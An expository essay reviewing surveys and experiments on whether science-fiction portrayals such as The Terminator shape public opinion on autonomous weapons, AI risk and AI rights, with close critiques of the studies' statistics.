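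Gregory McNeal made this accusation in Forbes in early 2013. He wrote that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify legally, morally and technically complex questions. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answered him that year on the blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that the charge makes sense only if calling the weapons killer robots makes people more afraid of them.

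She tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. In the first question, half read dry military language about weapons and the other half read about "lethal robots". In the second, which asked about a campaign for a ban, half read "autonomous weapons" and half "killer robots". The answers barely differed between wordings. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

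The university's press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points for the whole poll. The margin for a difference between two halves of a sample is about twice as large, so a shift of five or six points could have gone unnoticed. Carpenter's result rules out the idea that the label created most of the opposition, but the label could still have increased it modestly.

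One reader of her post worried about the opposite effect, that a comic-book phrase would help opponents laugh the issue off. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too and had found neither effect. From her conversations with campaigners, she thought they had picked the label to interest journalists.

When government experts met at the United Nations in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *Robocop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Carpenter, who collected these examples in Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, also found a few reports that showed Cylons.

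For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and took part in the campaign's main events as an observer. She found that killer-robot fiction did not drive the activists in the way commentators assumed. Carpenter had already said in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's own organisations, were responsible for most of the science-fiction framing. But Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, also used this framing in two posts that Carpenter cited in 2016. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's website in February 2014, and a post for Human Rights Watch three months later warned of science fiction becoming reality.

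Carpenter also found that references to films helped opponents talk to each other. A military lawyer and a disarmament activist may agree on very little, but if both have seen *Battlestar Galactica*, they can joke about it. She thinks such jokes ease the tension in an argument and make opponents feel they belong to the same group of nerds. Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups had joked with film titles in much the same way.

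Activists are no better than anyone else at reporting what has influenced them, and those who have just been accused of scaremongering have a reason to play down the films' influence. Carpenter could partly check their answers by watching them at work, but an observer at a conference can't see why someone joined a campaign years earlier.

### Young and Carpenter's experiment

Kevin Young and Carpenter published a more ambitious test in International Studies Quarterly in 2018. As they explain in an article for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and also which of a list of popular films and series they had seen. Several of the titles had killer robots in them. This gave the researchers three things to compare:

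- Wording: whether people who read "killer robots" opposed the weapons more than people who read a neutral term.
- Order: whether people who answered the film questions first, and so had films in mind, opposed the weapons more than people who answered them last. This is a test of priming.
- Viewing: whether people who had seen many of the films opposed the weapons more than people who had seen few.

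The wording made no significant difference, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors that might have hidden an effect. They describe an earlier exploratory analysis, apparently Carpenter's from 2013, that had the same result. Both samples contained 1,000 Americans, so the two analyses may use the same interviews and amount to a single test of the label.

Putting the film questions first made no significant difference across the whole sample either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. When asked to explain their views in their own words, only a few people mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that fear of the weapons themselves explains the opposition better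 than the campaigners' language does, and that films may influence a small group of fans.

The result for the fans is an interaction, meaning that the effect of priming depends on how many films a person has seen. A main effect is a difference between everyone who got one version of the survey and everyone who got the other. Interactions are harder to establish because they require comparing smaller groups.

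Suppose that the most devoted viewers are a tenth of the sample, or 100 people, and that half of them answered the film questions first. (The proportion is invented.) If individual answers have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard errors, which measure how far chance alone typically moves an estimate, are:

$$SE_{\text{main}} = s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500}+\tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 0.06s$$

$$SE_{\text{interaction}} = s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{50}+\tfrac{1}{450}+\tfrac{1}{450}} \approx 0.21s$$

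By convention, an estimate counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. A main effect would reach significance at a *d* of about 0.12, well below what psychologists call small, but the interaction would need about 0.41, which is nearly medium. When only large estimates can reach significance, those that do tend to exaggerate the true effect, because chance helped make them large enough.

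A survey like this also lets researchers look for an effect in many groups, such as fans, men, the young or veterans. If someone tests ten groups with no real effect, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one result looks significant at the 5% level. Young and Carpenter had a reason to look at fans, since their subject was science fiction, so their result is more credible than a similar one about left-handed people would be. It would be more credible still if a second survey found the same effect.

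The study randomized only the order of the questions, not who was a fan, so the fans' age or distrust of the army, for example, could explain the result. Half of the sample also reported their viewing after answering questions about weapons. Someone who had just objected to killer robots might more easily remember having seen *The Terminator*, which would make opponents of the weapons look like bigger fans than they are.

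The null results also have limits. Reading a list of titles is a much weaker reminder than watching a film or even seeing a picture from one, as in a later experiment that used a Terminator image. If priming raised opposition by a *d* of 0.4 among a tenth of the population and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.04, far too small for a survey of this size to detect.

### Would people fear the weapons without the films?

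Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says in his book that he is continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate. He wonders whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). *Adopting AI* (2023), which reports surveys from 2018 and 2020, speculates that such films, along with general ethical concerns, may help explain why Americans support autonomous weapons less than other military uses of AI, such as cyber defence.

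Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, answers this kind of argument by pointing out that robots in American film and television vary widely, and that many of the armed ones are not out to destroy humanity. She asks why people talking about weapons keep choosing the robot uprising. She suspects that they already worry about machines that kill on their own, and choose the film that suits the worry. That would explain why the Terminator comes up so often in the debate, even if the film changed nobody's mind. But *The Terminator* is also more famous than most films about friendly robots, and people tend to use examples that everyone knows.

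Carpenter's experiments address McNeal's complaint better than Scharre's question. McNeal objected to the campaign's language, but changing it made almost no difference. Scharre is asking how decades of exposure to the films affected people. Both halves of Carpenter's sample had that exposure, so comparing them can't show its effect.

Other experiments suggest that people's views of these weapons are not fixed by an image they already have in mind. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that opposition depends on context, and that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. In *Adopting AI*, average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 when the question specified a situation of high importance to national security. *Does the public support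 the usage of autonomous weapons?*, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that information about risk, such as the chance of hitting the wrong target, changed people's views, while the identity of the enemy did not. This suggests that people were thinking about the weapon itself, since someone who was mainly picturing Skynet would have less reason to care how accurate it was.

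The treaty the campaign wanted does not exist yet. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but decisions there need consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At the convention's next review conference, due in November 2026, governments are supposed to consider the results of an expert group's work. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has kept its most criticised phrase, but the name is poor evidence that diplomats still discuss films.

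## Do films make people fear AI? Surveys and experiments since 2015

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The report warns that exaggerated hopes and fears about AI, along with too many humanoid robots in portrayals of it, can affect public confidence. It says this may lead to misinformed debate and have serious consequences for research, funding and regulation.

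### The Royal Society's claim

They reason that most people, knowing little about how AI works, judge it by the applications they have used and by common stories about its future. In English-speaking countries those stories tend towards extremes, in which AI either abolishes disease and work or enslaves everyone. A public that fears the wrong things may argue about humanoid robots and neglect bias or privacy. Politicians may then regulate too heavily, either to please voters or because they have heard the same stories.

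The evidence for this came from four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society says the result is not a systematic review. Workshops are a good way to collect ideas about how films might affect people, but experts from different fields could agree that *The Terminator* frightens the public and still be wrong.

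An analysis of film subtitles found that losing control was a recurring theme in films about AI. Members of the public were also concerned about control when the Royal Society brought them together earlier to discuss machine learning. The films may have taught people to worry about it, but screenwriters also write about things that already worry people, so the match doesn't show whether the films or the worry came first.

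The workshops also looked at accounts, mainly non-fictional, of earlier arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. Some participants thought fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it made the people who worked on the technology take safety seriously. So even if films do make people fear AI, that fear may not be harmful.

The press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), is less cautious and says that "we must diversify" the way popular culture represents AI to secure public confidence. That advice assumes that the films have reduced confidence. Surveys and experiments can test this assumption without settling what good regulation would look like.

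### What science-fiction viewers think of AI

The simplest test is to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. In March 2020 the National Opinion Research Center interviewed a representative sample of about 1,900 American adults. The University of Delaware published the first results that August, and they suggested the opposite of the Royal Society's claim. Of frequent science fiction viewers, 67% thought more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating, given how often AI is the villain.

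These are raw percentages, though, and another result from the same survey is a reason to distrust them. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63% supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't, which is also a 12-point gap. People who like new technology probably buy gadgets, watch the films and support AI research.

A gap like this could even hide a harmful effect. In an invented example, watching science fiction lowers support for AI by 5 percentage points, from 80% to 75% among technology enthusiasts and from 45% to 40% among everyone else. If 80% of viewers but only 30% of non-viewers are enthusiasts, then 68% of all viewers support AI, compared with about 56% of non-viewers. These totals are similar to the real ones, even though watching the films lowered support in both groups.

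Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did so with the same survey in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They averaged the answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). Science-fiction viewing no longer predicted support to a statistically significant degree once they adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, deference to scientists, reliance on technology and several other factors.

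They also interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. This let them ask whether viewers had changed their minds more than other people had. They predicted each person's autumn score from the spring score, the amount of science fiction the person watched, and the other traits:

$$\text{autumn score} = 0.48 \times \text{spring score} + 0.02 \times \text{viewing} + \dots$$

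Viewing runs from 0 for people who watched science fiction less than a few times a month to 3 for people who watched it nearly every day. The most frequent viewers should end up 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 points higher than the least frequent ones, a very small difference on a scale from 0 to 4. The 0.02 estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so across the full viewing scale the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.12 points to a rise of about 0.24. If the adjustments worked, a large fall in support over those six months is very unlikely.

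That is fairly strong evidence against a fast effect, but it tells us little about slow cultivation, since for someone who had watched robot uprisings since 1984, most of any change would have happened before the first interview. Few people have avoided these stories altogether, either. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Brewer's survey also asked about science fiction in general, so it did not distinguish people who watch stories about Skynet from those who watch stories about Data, the helpful android of *Star Trek*.

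The survey also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named something from science fiction. Only 35 of 1,936 people mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. Over 500 thought of robots. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to describe AI as a danger, and people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as people who didn't. This is consistent with people picturing a revolt without expecting one. However, many answers were only a word or two long, so people may have had worries that they didn't type.

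Brewer and colleagues did find links between science fiction and opinion when they also considered how often people followed technology news or talked about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted an autumn score of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that news about AI, which was mostly favourable in 2020, helped fans to see the frightening films as far-fetched, while conversations dwelt on those films because they are more interesting to talk about. The study didn't test these explanations, though both are plausible.

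Those figures describe people at the far ends of the scales, and someone who talks about technology every day usually also follows technology news. For a person who does both nearly every day, the published coefficients imply that near-daily science fiction lowers support by about 0.2 points. Adding all the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

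### Supporting AI and worrying about it

Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, whereas the Delaware survey found them keener on AI. These findings are compatible, because a person can want more AI and still oppose its use in weapons. Someone who thinks AI will be very powerful has reason to be both excited and worried, while someone who thinks it is mostly hype has no reason to be either.

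Hopeful stories about AI can cause worry too. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) described eight common narratives about AI to members of the British public, four hopeful and four frightening. According to Kelley and colleagues, a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement, which must include at least one of the hopeful ones. Replacing the Terminator with something friendlier may therefore reassure people less than the Royal Society hopes. The survey measured reactions to descriptions of these narratives, and does not establish whether films are the reason for those reactions.

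*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports another American survey, of 1,222 people in the spring of 2020, which asked more directly about entertainment. When asked to tick what AI can do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs and 228 chose taking over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

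The Royal Society's claim depends on viewers seeing the frightening films as frightening, and respondents were less sure that they were. About 35% said that the Terminator films portray AI negatively, 16% said positively, and 40% said a mixture of the two. This split is reasonable, because a Terminator protects the heroes from the second film onwards. It is harder to see why 18% thought that *The Matrix* portrays AI positively, and some of them may have answered carelessly. Only 35% found the AI in the Terminator films realistic, and 29% said the same of *The Matrix*. Respondents thought the AI was more realistic in *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, and *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

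How much people had learned from entertainment mattered less than whether they believed it. These percentages are calculated from the counts that Nader and colleagues published, and they leave out nearly half of the sample, who took no position on whether entertainment portrays AI realistically:

| Belief about AI | Find AI in entertainment realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
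| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about its future (of those who were optimistic or pessimistic) | 83% | 64% |

People who find the films realistic are somewhat more inclined to believe in a takeover and also much more optimistic. Of this group, 83% were optimistic, compared with 64% of the others. The researchers say that they were 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic, but that figure is a ratio of odds (83 to 17 against 64 to 36). The proportion of optimists was only 1.3 times as high.

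The gap on a takeover is the least reliable of the four. The researchers report a p-value of .005, which would mean that chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. A standard test on the four published counts gives about .19, so chance could easily have produced it. The researchers' test may have included the people who took no position. Even if the gap is real, someone who already expects a takeover has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic, so the belief may come before the opinion of the film.

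The two middle rows give more support to the Royal Society's fear that exaggerated stories would distract people from more ordinary problems. People who found such stories realistic were less likely to mention jobs and surveillance. But people who know a lot about surveillance may be less likely to find a film about robots realistic, which would produce the same pattern without any distraction.

### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

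The March 2020 survey also contained an experiment, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, reported separately. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. Chance then decided which of four texts and which of four sets of pictures came with it:

- The texts were an optimistic sentence about making people safer and solving the world's problems, an alarming sentence which ended with the words "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences, or neither.
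- The pictures showed Alexa and Siri, two real and friendly-looking robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron (the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film). The fourth group saw no pictures.

Everyone then answered the questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave the score from 0 to 4.

The pictures on their own made no significant difference (p = .25). The published results also limit how far apart two groups can have been. If $SS$ is the total variation that the analysis attributes to the pictures, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the sizes of two groups, then the gap between their averages is, at least roughly, no more than:

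$$\sqrt{SS\left(\tfrac{1}{n_i}+\tfrac{1}{n_j}\right)} = \sqrt{3.42\left(\tfrac{1}{548}+\tfrac{1}{453}\right)} \approx 0.12$$

People who saw Skynet and Ultron therefore scored at most about an eighth of a point below people who saw Alexa and Siri. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because chance may have reduced the measured difference, but a large effect is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

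The texts had slightly more effect. People who read the optimistic sentence averaged 2.59, and people who read the alarming one averaged 2.41. The group that read neither averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either. Bingaman and colleagues report a *d* of .17 for the difference between the two texts, though the printed averages give a figure nearer .20. At a *d* of .17, a randomly chosen reader of the optimistic sentence would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time. The score averages three answers, so moving one answer by one step changes it by a third of a point. The gap of 0.18 is equivalent to about half of one group moving one answer by one step, say from "somewhat support" to "strongly support".

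The texts and pictures also had a small joint effect. Of the 16 combinations, the alarming sentence with Skynet and Ultron produced the lowest average, 2.22, and the optimistic sentence with Alexa and Siri produced the highest, 2.70. The difference is almost half a point (*d* ≈ 0.57), but it doesn't show that scary images alone turn people against AI, because the sentences differed too.

It would be misleading, first because the two groups differ in both text and pictures. It is also misleading because they are the highest and lowest of 16, and some groups will always come out high or low by luck. Each group had about 120 people, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.91, so the standard error of each average was:

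$$\frac{0.91}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 0.083$$

With 16 groups, the highest and lowest averages typically differ by about 3.5 standard errors even if nothing has any effect. In this experiment that is 0.29 points, more than half of the observed gap.

Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because the combinations that came first and last were the ones common sense would predict. The optimistic sentence with one of the two friendly sets of pictures came first, and the alarming sentence with menacing pictures came last. If neither texts nor pictures mattered, both results would occur together in only about one in 120 experiments.

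It is fairer to compare people who read the same text. If the groups were about equal in size, people who read the alarming sentence averaged roughly 2.47 when they saw other pictures or none, so the pictures of Skynet and Ultron lowered support by about a quarter of a point. Since the menacing pictures made so little difference across all four texts together, they must have had almost no effect, or even slightly increased support, with the other three. The researchers suggest that people don't know what to conclude about AI from a picture of a Terminator until a sentence explains what it is supposed to mean. Reminding people of films had no overall effect in Young and Carpenter's experiment either.

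However, the only fiction participants saw was a logo and two stills, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The experiment shows the effect of putting a picture of a Terminator above a news story, which British newspapers often do, according to the Royal Society. It can't show the effect of watching a whole Terminator film.

### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a whole film, though not a frightening one. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview a man who claims to have invented a time machine. Both films are science fiction, and the students found them equally absorbing. They answered questions about robots that care for the elderly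 after the film and again online about two weeks later.

The students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was nearly as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, with a difference of 0.16 points straight after the film (p = .54) and 0.12 points after two weeks (p = .65).

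The paper's summary nonetheless links the film to greater acceptance of robots, by an indirect route. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their own lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strength of the three links gives the size of the indirect effect:

$$1.00 \times 0.38 \times 0.79 \approx 0.30$$

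This estimate was statistically significant both times. It is larger than the total difference of 0.16, so the film must also have put students off in some other way. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a care robot may make some people like it less.

Only the first link was tested experimentally, because the study randomised which students saw the film but not which students felt that robots fitted their lives. Students who already liked robots may have answered all of the questions favourably, which would make the second and third links look causal when they were not.

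The study was also too small to show whether the film affected willingness. With groups of 29 and 27 people, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.5 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a small or even a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers did show, fairly convincingly, that one film can teach people what a machine might be for, and that they still remember two weeks later.

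They add that a film that presents technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might produce more negative results. Bingaman's pictures and a gentle comedy are no substitute for such a film. To test the Royal Society's claim, researchers would need to have half of a group of several hundred people watch *The Terminator* from beginning to end, then ask the whole group about AI a few weeks later.

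Experiments with written stories give some hints about whether films make people fear AI. Appel and colleagues describe work in which Rapp and others put information into stories and later quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used what they had read in fantastic stories, but less than what they had read in everyday ones. Perhaps when people dismiss a dragon or a time machine as made up, they also dismiss some of the facts that came with it. In another experiment, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it.

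### Reading a warning

A more recent experiment shows that a single session can change people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed Americans about AI before and after having them read several articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They mainly wanted to test the common complaint that journalists mislead the public by writing as if AI systems think and decide. Some participants read articles with such language and others read versions without it. The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI.

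To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers gave another group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this group who passed a reading test changed their views substantially. They also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards.

None of these texts was fiction. The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform who had to prove that they had read carefully, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, several pages of argument about real risks influenced them, whereas in Bingaman's experiment one alarming sentence had little effect and a picture of a Terminator on its own had even less. The articles gave people reasons to think that a disaster could happen, while *The Terminator* depicts one without giving its audience much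 reason to think that a real defence computer would behave like Skynet.

It is hard to attribute fear of AI to films in 2026, when people can read warnings about AI in any newspaper. The surveys by Brewer, Nader and their colleagues predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At the time, many respondents knew little about AI beyond Alexa and films. If films had strongly shaped opinion, the effect should have been easier to find then than it is now.

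### Comparing countries

In its press release, the Royal Society contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat hero of a long-running Japanese comic. It said Western stories mostly show aggressive machines, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool. If stories shape opinion, people in Japan should be more relaxed about AI than people in Britain or America.

Some international polls fit this idea. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, cited by Kelley and colleagues, 41% of people expected AI mostly to help their country over the next 20 years, and 30% expected it mostly to do harm. People in Asia were more favourable than people in Western countries.

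Asia and the West also differ in incomes, jobs, governments and the age of their populations, all of which could affect how people feel about new technology. Most people in Asia live outside Japan and did not grow up with Doraemon. Hollywood sells its films almost everywhere, so people in countries that view AI favourably may have seen the Terminator as well. Japanese fiction also has robots that rebel, such as Tezuka's Blue Knight, and a Japanese studio made "The Second Renaissance".

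In one of the larger comparisons, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States in July 2019. People's feelings about AI fell into four groups (exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic), and the mixture varied between countries. The researchers warn that online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria don't represent the whole population, and that people on Indian panels are especially likely to give the answers they think are wanted. Optimistic results from India may therefore partly reflect this tendency.

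The study included 10,005 people but only eight countries, so it has just eight cases for testing whether a country's stories shape its opinions. Dozens of differences between those countries could explain any pattern that appears. Researchers would learn more by comparing people within one country, such as Japanese adults who grew up with stories about friendly robots and neighbours of the same age and income who never liked such stories.

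## Public views on AI rights, and what fiction adds to them, 2017–2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should one day become "electronic persons", responsible for paying for any damage they caused. The request passed by 396 votes to 123 but didn't bind the Commission. Most of the document deals with matters such as insurance and safety testing, but its preamble opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. A later passage applies Asimov's laws to the people who design and operate robots, on the grounds that nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

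The proposal was meant to address liability when a robot goes on learning after its sale and then injures someone in a way that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen. The victim may struggle to show that anyone was at fault. A robot with legal personhood and its own fund could pay compensation, much as a company does. Victims could sue the robot whether or not it felt anything. In "The Second Renaissance" (2003), by contrast, the robot on trial, B1-66ER, wanted protection from its owner.

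In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the European Parliament's idea of giving robots legal personality. They denied that liability would be impossible to prove, and argued that a company, unlike a robot, always has people behind it. They also blamed the proposal partly on a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction" and by sensational announcements in the press. A few months earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced that it was making a robot called Sophia a citizen. The proposal's preamble shows that the politicians knew the stories, but it is weak evidence that the stories gave them the idea, since the scheme resembles company law much more than *R.U.R.* In October 2020 Parliament reversed its position, saying that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

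### Which rights people would grant

Experts were debating AI rights, but hardly anyone had asked the public about them. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 Americans recruited online about eleven possible rights, including the rights to sue and be sued, hold assets, enter contracts, choose an occupation, receive pay, and continue existing. Participants rated their agreement with each right, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

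On average, respondents rejected all of the eleven rights except a right against cruel treatment and punishment. They were most opposed to the right to hold assets and the right to life. One version of the question defined the right to life as meaning that nobody should be able to turn off or kill an AI program. It made no difference whether the question mentioned robots or AI programs.

People can support a ban on cruelty to robots without believing that robots suffer. The researcher Kate Darling, who proposed this protection for social robots, borrowed Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to each other.

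Lima and colleagues then tried to correct what they saw as misconceptions. Each participant read one of four short sets of cards, which took about a minute and a half, and rated the rights again. The average rise in support, on the same four-point range, depended on the message:

| Message | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Companies, a New Zealand river and other non-humans already have legal rights | 0.41 |
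| Scholars disagree about what an entity needs in order to be a legal person | 0.14 |
| Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 0.13 |

A fourth message, which explained directly that legal persons need not be human, had the second-largest effect. The messages did not move the average response from disagreement to agreement on any of the ten rejected rights. The average for the right to sue and be sued, for example, rose from −0.83 to −0.55. However, about 17% of the people who had opposed rights overall came to favour them.

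The study had no group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the rise may come from repetition or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped for. Lima and colleagues concede that all four messages arguably favour AI rights. But repetition alone can't explain why views shifted three times as much among people who read about companies and rivers as among those who read about slaves and women.

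The message that most resembles the argument of "The Second Renaissance" had the least effect. This is awkward for the film, which makes most of its case by comparing machines with enslaved and persecuted people. But a few cards about history are much less moving than a mob attacking an android, and the researchers suspect that participants didn't connect the cards with machines. The message about companies also had an unfair advantage, because it named some of the rights in the questionnaire.

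Other surveys have found similar attitudes to AI. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (2022), an online survey of 439 people, found that they were more willing to grant robots access to energy and updates than the right to vote or own property. In a study collected in *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), Martínez and Winter asked Americans to assume that sentient AI existed. About a third would grant it legal personhood in at least some cases, the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the study, which included animals, companies and people not yet born. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that more respondents supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems that have experiences, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

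### Protect it, and ban it

The most useful polls on this subject are the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. The institute questioned 3,500 American adults in one round in 2021 and two in 2023. The newest published figures, in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), come from a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people surveyed in November and December 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another round in 2025 but doesn't give its results.

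In 2021, 58% of the survey's respondents agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in ..." The figure rose to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion". With samples of about a thousand, the eight-point rise is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but Pauketat and her co-authors advise caution about trends in the survey.

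In 2021, 37% agreed with another statement, "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs," and in 2023, 38% did. More people support vaguer kinds of consideration. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI should be treated with respect.

Do the same people want both respect and a ban? Some of them must, because the two majorities are too large to avoid each other:

$$P(\text{respect and ban}) \geq 0.71 + 0.62 - 1 = 0.33$$

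So at least about a third of respondents held both views. The figure is approximate because the people with no opinion may differ between the two questions. The same calculation gives a minimum of zero for people who supported both legal rights and a ban, though many very likely did.

People can consistently support a ban on sentient AI and still want it protected if it is built, just as someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still insist that the ones already born see a vet. They may even support the ban because they think a sentient machine would have claims on us. They may also support it because they are afraid of the machine, and the percentage in favor doesn't separate the two motives.

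Before the 2021 results came out, a few dozen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus predicted a median of 24% support for the ban and 15% for legal rights. Both predictions were less than half the actual figures. The forecasters underestimated both the public's sympathy and its caution, which suggests that the two are not simply opposites. But survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, especially on a subject they have never considered, which would raise both numbers.

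Most respondents were probably thinking of a hypothetical machine, something many of them knew mainly from stories. In 2024, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, 45% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Only 35% thought sentient AI was possible, the same as in 2021, so a growing belief that it could exist doesn't explain the rise in support for a ban.

### Science-fiction fans and moral concern

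The best direct evidence on fandom comes from *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022), which surveyed 300 Americans and analysed the answers of 283 to see which of many traits went with moral concern for AI. It measured fandom with four statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", each rated from 1 to 7.

Fandom was among the strongest predictors. Each extra point on the fan scale was associated with a rating 4.3 points higher, out of 100, for how much mind people expected future AI to have. It was also associated with a score 0.38 points lower on a seven-point measure of excluding AI from considerations such as fairness. The least and most enthusiastic fans are six points apart on the fan scale, which gives differences of about 26 points and 2.3 points, large effects by the standards of this research. However, fandom did not significantly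 predict how widely people's moral concern extended across refugees, chickens, coral reefs and machines.

Pauketat and Anthis added their predictors in steps, and each published figure adjusts only for traits added in the same step or earlier. The figures for fandom therefore adjust for age, politics and how often people encountered AI, but not for liking for technology or positive feelings about AI such as admiration and excitement, which were strong predictors themselves. In the American survey by Brewer and his colleagues, science-fiction viewers' greater support for AI was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for traits of that kind. The same adjustment could have removed some of the link between fandom and moral concern here.

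The fan scale also measures belonging to a group, which isn't the same as watching films. A person may have seen every Terminator film without feeling glad to be a fan of anything. The scale doesn't distinguish someone who grew up with Astro Boy from someone who prefers violent stories about machines.

The 2024 AIMS survey came closer to measuring exposure by asking how often people read or watched material about robots and AI, such as stories, films, comics, news and academic papers. People who did so more often expressed more moral concern for AI, and the analysis implies that they also felt less threatened by it. This does not fit well with the idea that AI stories mostly frighten people. However, the question covered product descriptions as well as fiction such as *Westworld*, and people who read robotics conference papers are unlikely to be typical viewers.

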